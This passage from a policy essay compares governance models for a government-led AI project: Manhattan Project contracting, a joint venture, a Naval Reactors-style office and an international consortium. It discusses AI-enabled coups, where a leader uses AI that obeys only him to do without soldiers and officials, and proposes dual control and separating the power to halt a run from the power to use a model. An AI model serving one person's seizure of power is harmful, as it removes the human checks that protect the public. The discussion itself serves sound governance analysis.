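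The original Manhattan Project put the contracts under one Army general, Leslie Groves, who could also settle most engineering disputes. He still relied on contractors to disagree with his scientists. Physicists in Chicago designed the first large plutonium reactor with 1,500 fuel channels, and engineers at the chemical company DuPont insisted on about 500 more as a margin. When a by-product of the chain reaction unexpectedly shut the reactor down in September 1944, the extra channels let the operators add enough fuel to keep it running. A government that took over AI development could lose this kind of disagreement if it turned the developers into suppliers that only followed orders.

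The commission wanted the program in order to beat China. The main objection is that this goal would put the officials with the power to stop work under orders to hurry. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would be hard to hide and that a frightened rival might sabotage it. A pause for safety would then seem to help China, as it already does to many people in Washington.

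Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a looser merger. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he imagined developers, cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, with the main researchers working at a secure site. The developers' scientists would still direct much of the technical work under a government chain of command, while the Defense Department or a similar agency would hold the contracts. This could give officials the knowledge they now lack, but merging the leading developers would also remove the competitors who have reason to expose each other's failures. Anthropic found its problem at Irregular because it went looking after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an attack.

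An office modelled on Naval Reactors would go further. Its director would both direct the technical work and control the contracts, and could stop a training run without asking another agency. But naval reactors have only one buyer, while AI developers have millions of customers and could turn down the government's money. Congress would therefore have to make the director's orders legally binding, which would make the office as much a regulator as a customer. The office would also need engineers as good as the developers' own, and developers pay engineers far more than the government does.

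Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that an international consortium should do all the most advanced AI development, while member countries banned it everywhere else. The consortium would direct its own researchers and wouldn't need a contractor for the central work. Its members could presumably stop a run through its governing body. The plan would remove the race between companies, but it would require rival governments to trust one laboratory and to detect anyone building another.

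All four arrangements would give a small group control over very powerful systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger that such a group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader whose AI could do their work and obeyed only him would not need them. A private developer's chief executive could present the same danger, so leaving everything to companies does not remove it. But a government project would combine the technology with an army and the authority to keep its work secret.

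Dual control could reduce the danger, for example by requiring two bodies that answer to different authorities to agree before anyone changes whose instructions a model follows. It would be safer still to separate the power to stop a training run from the power to use the resulting model, because an office that could only inspect and halt would never have a model of its own to command. Such an office could still misuse its authority to cause delay or to punish a company that had annoyed the President, as Anthropic had in 2026, so companies would need a quick appeal to a court.
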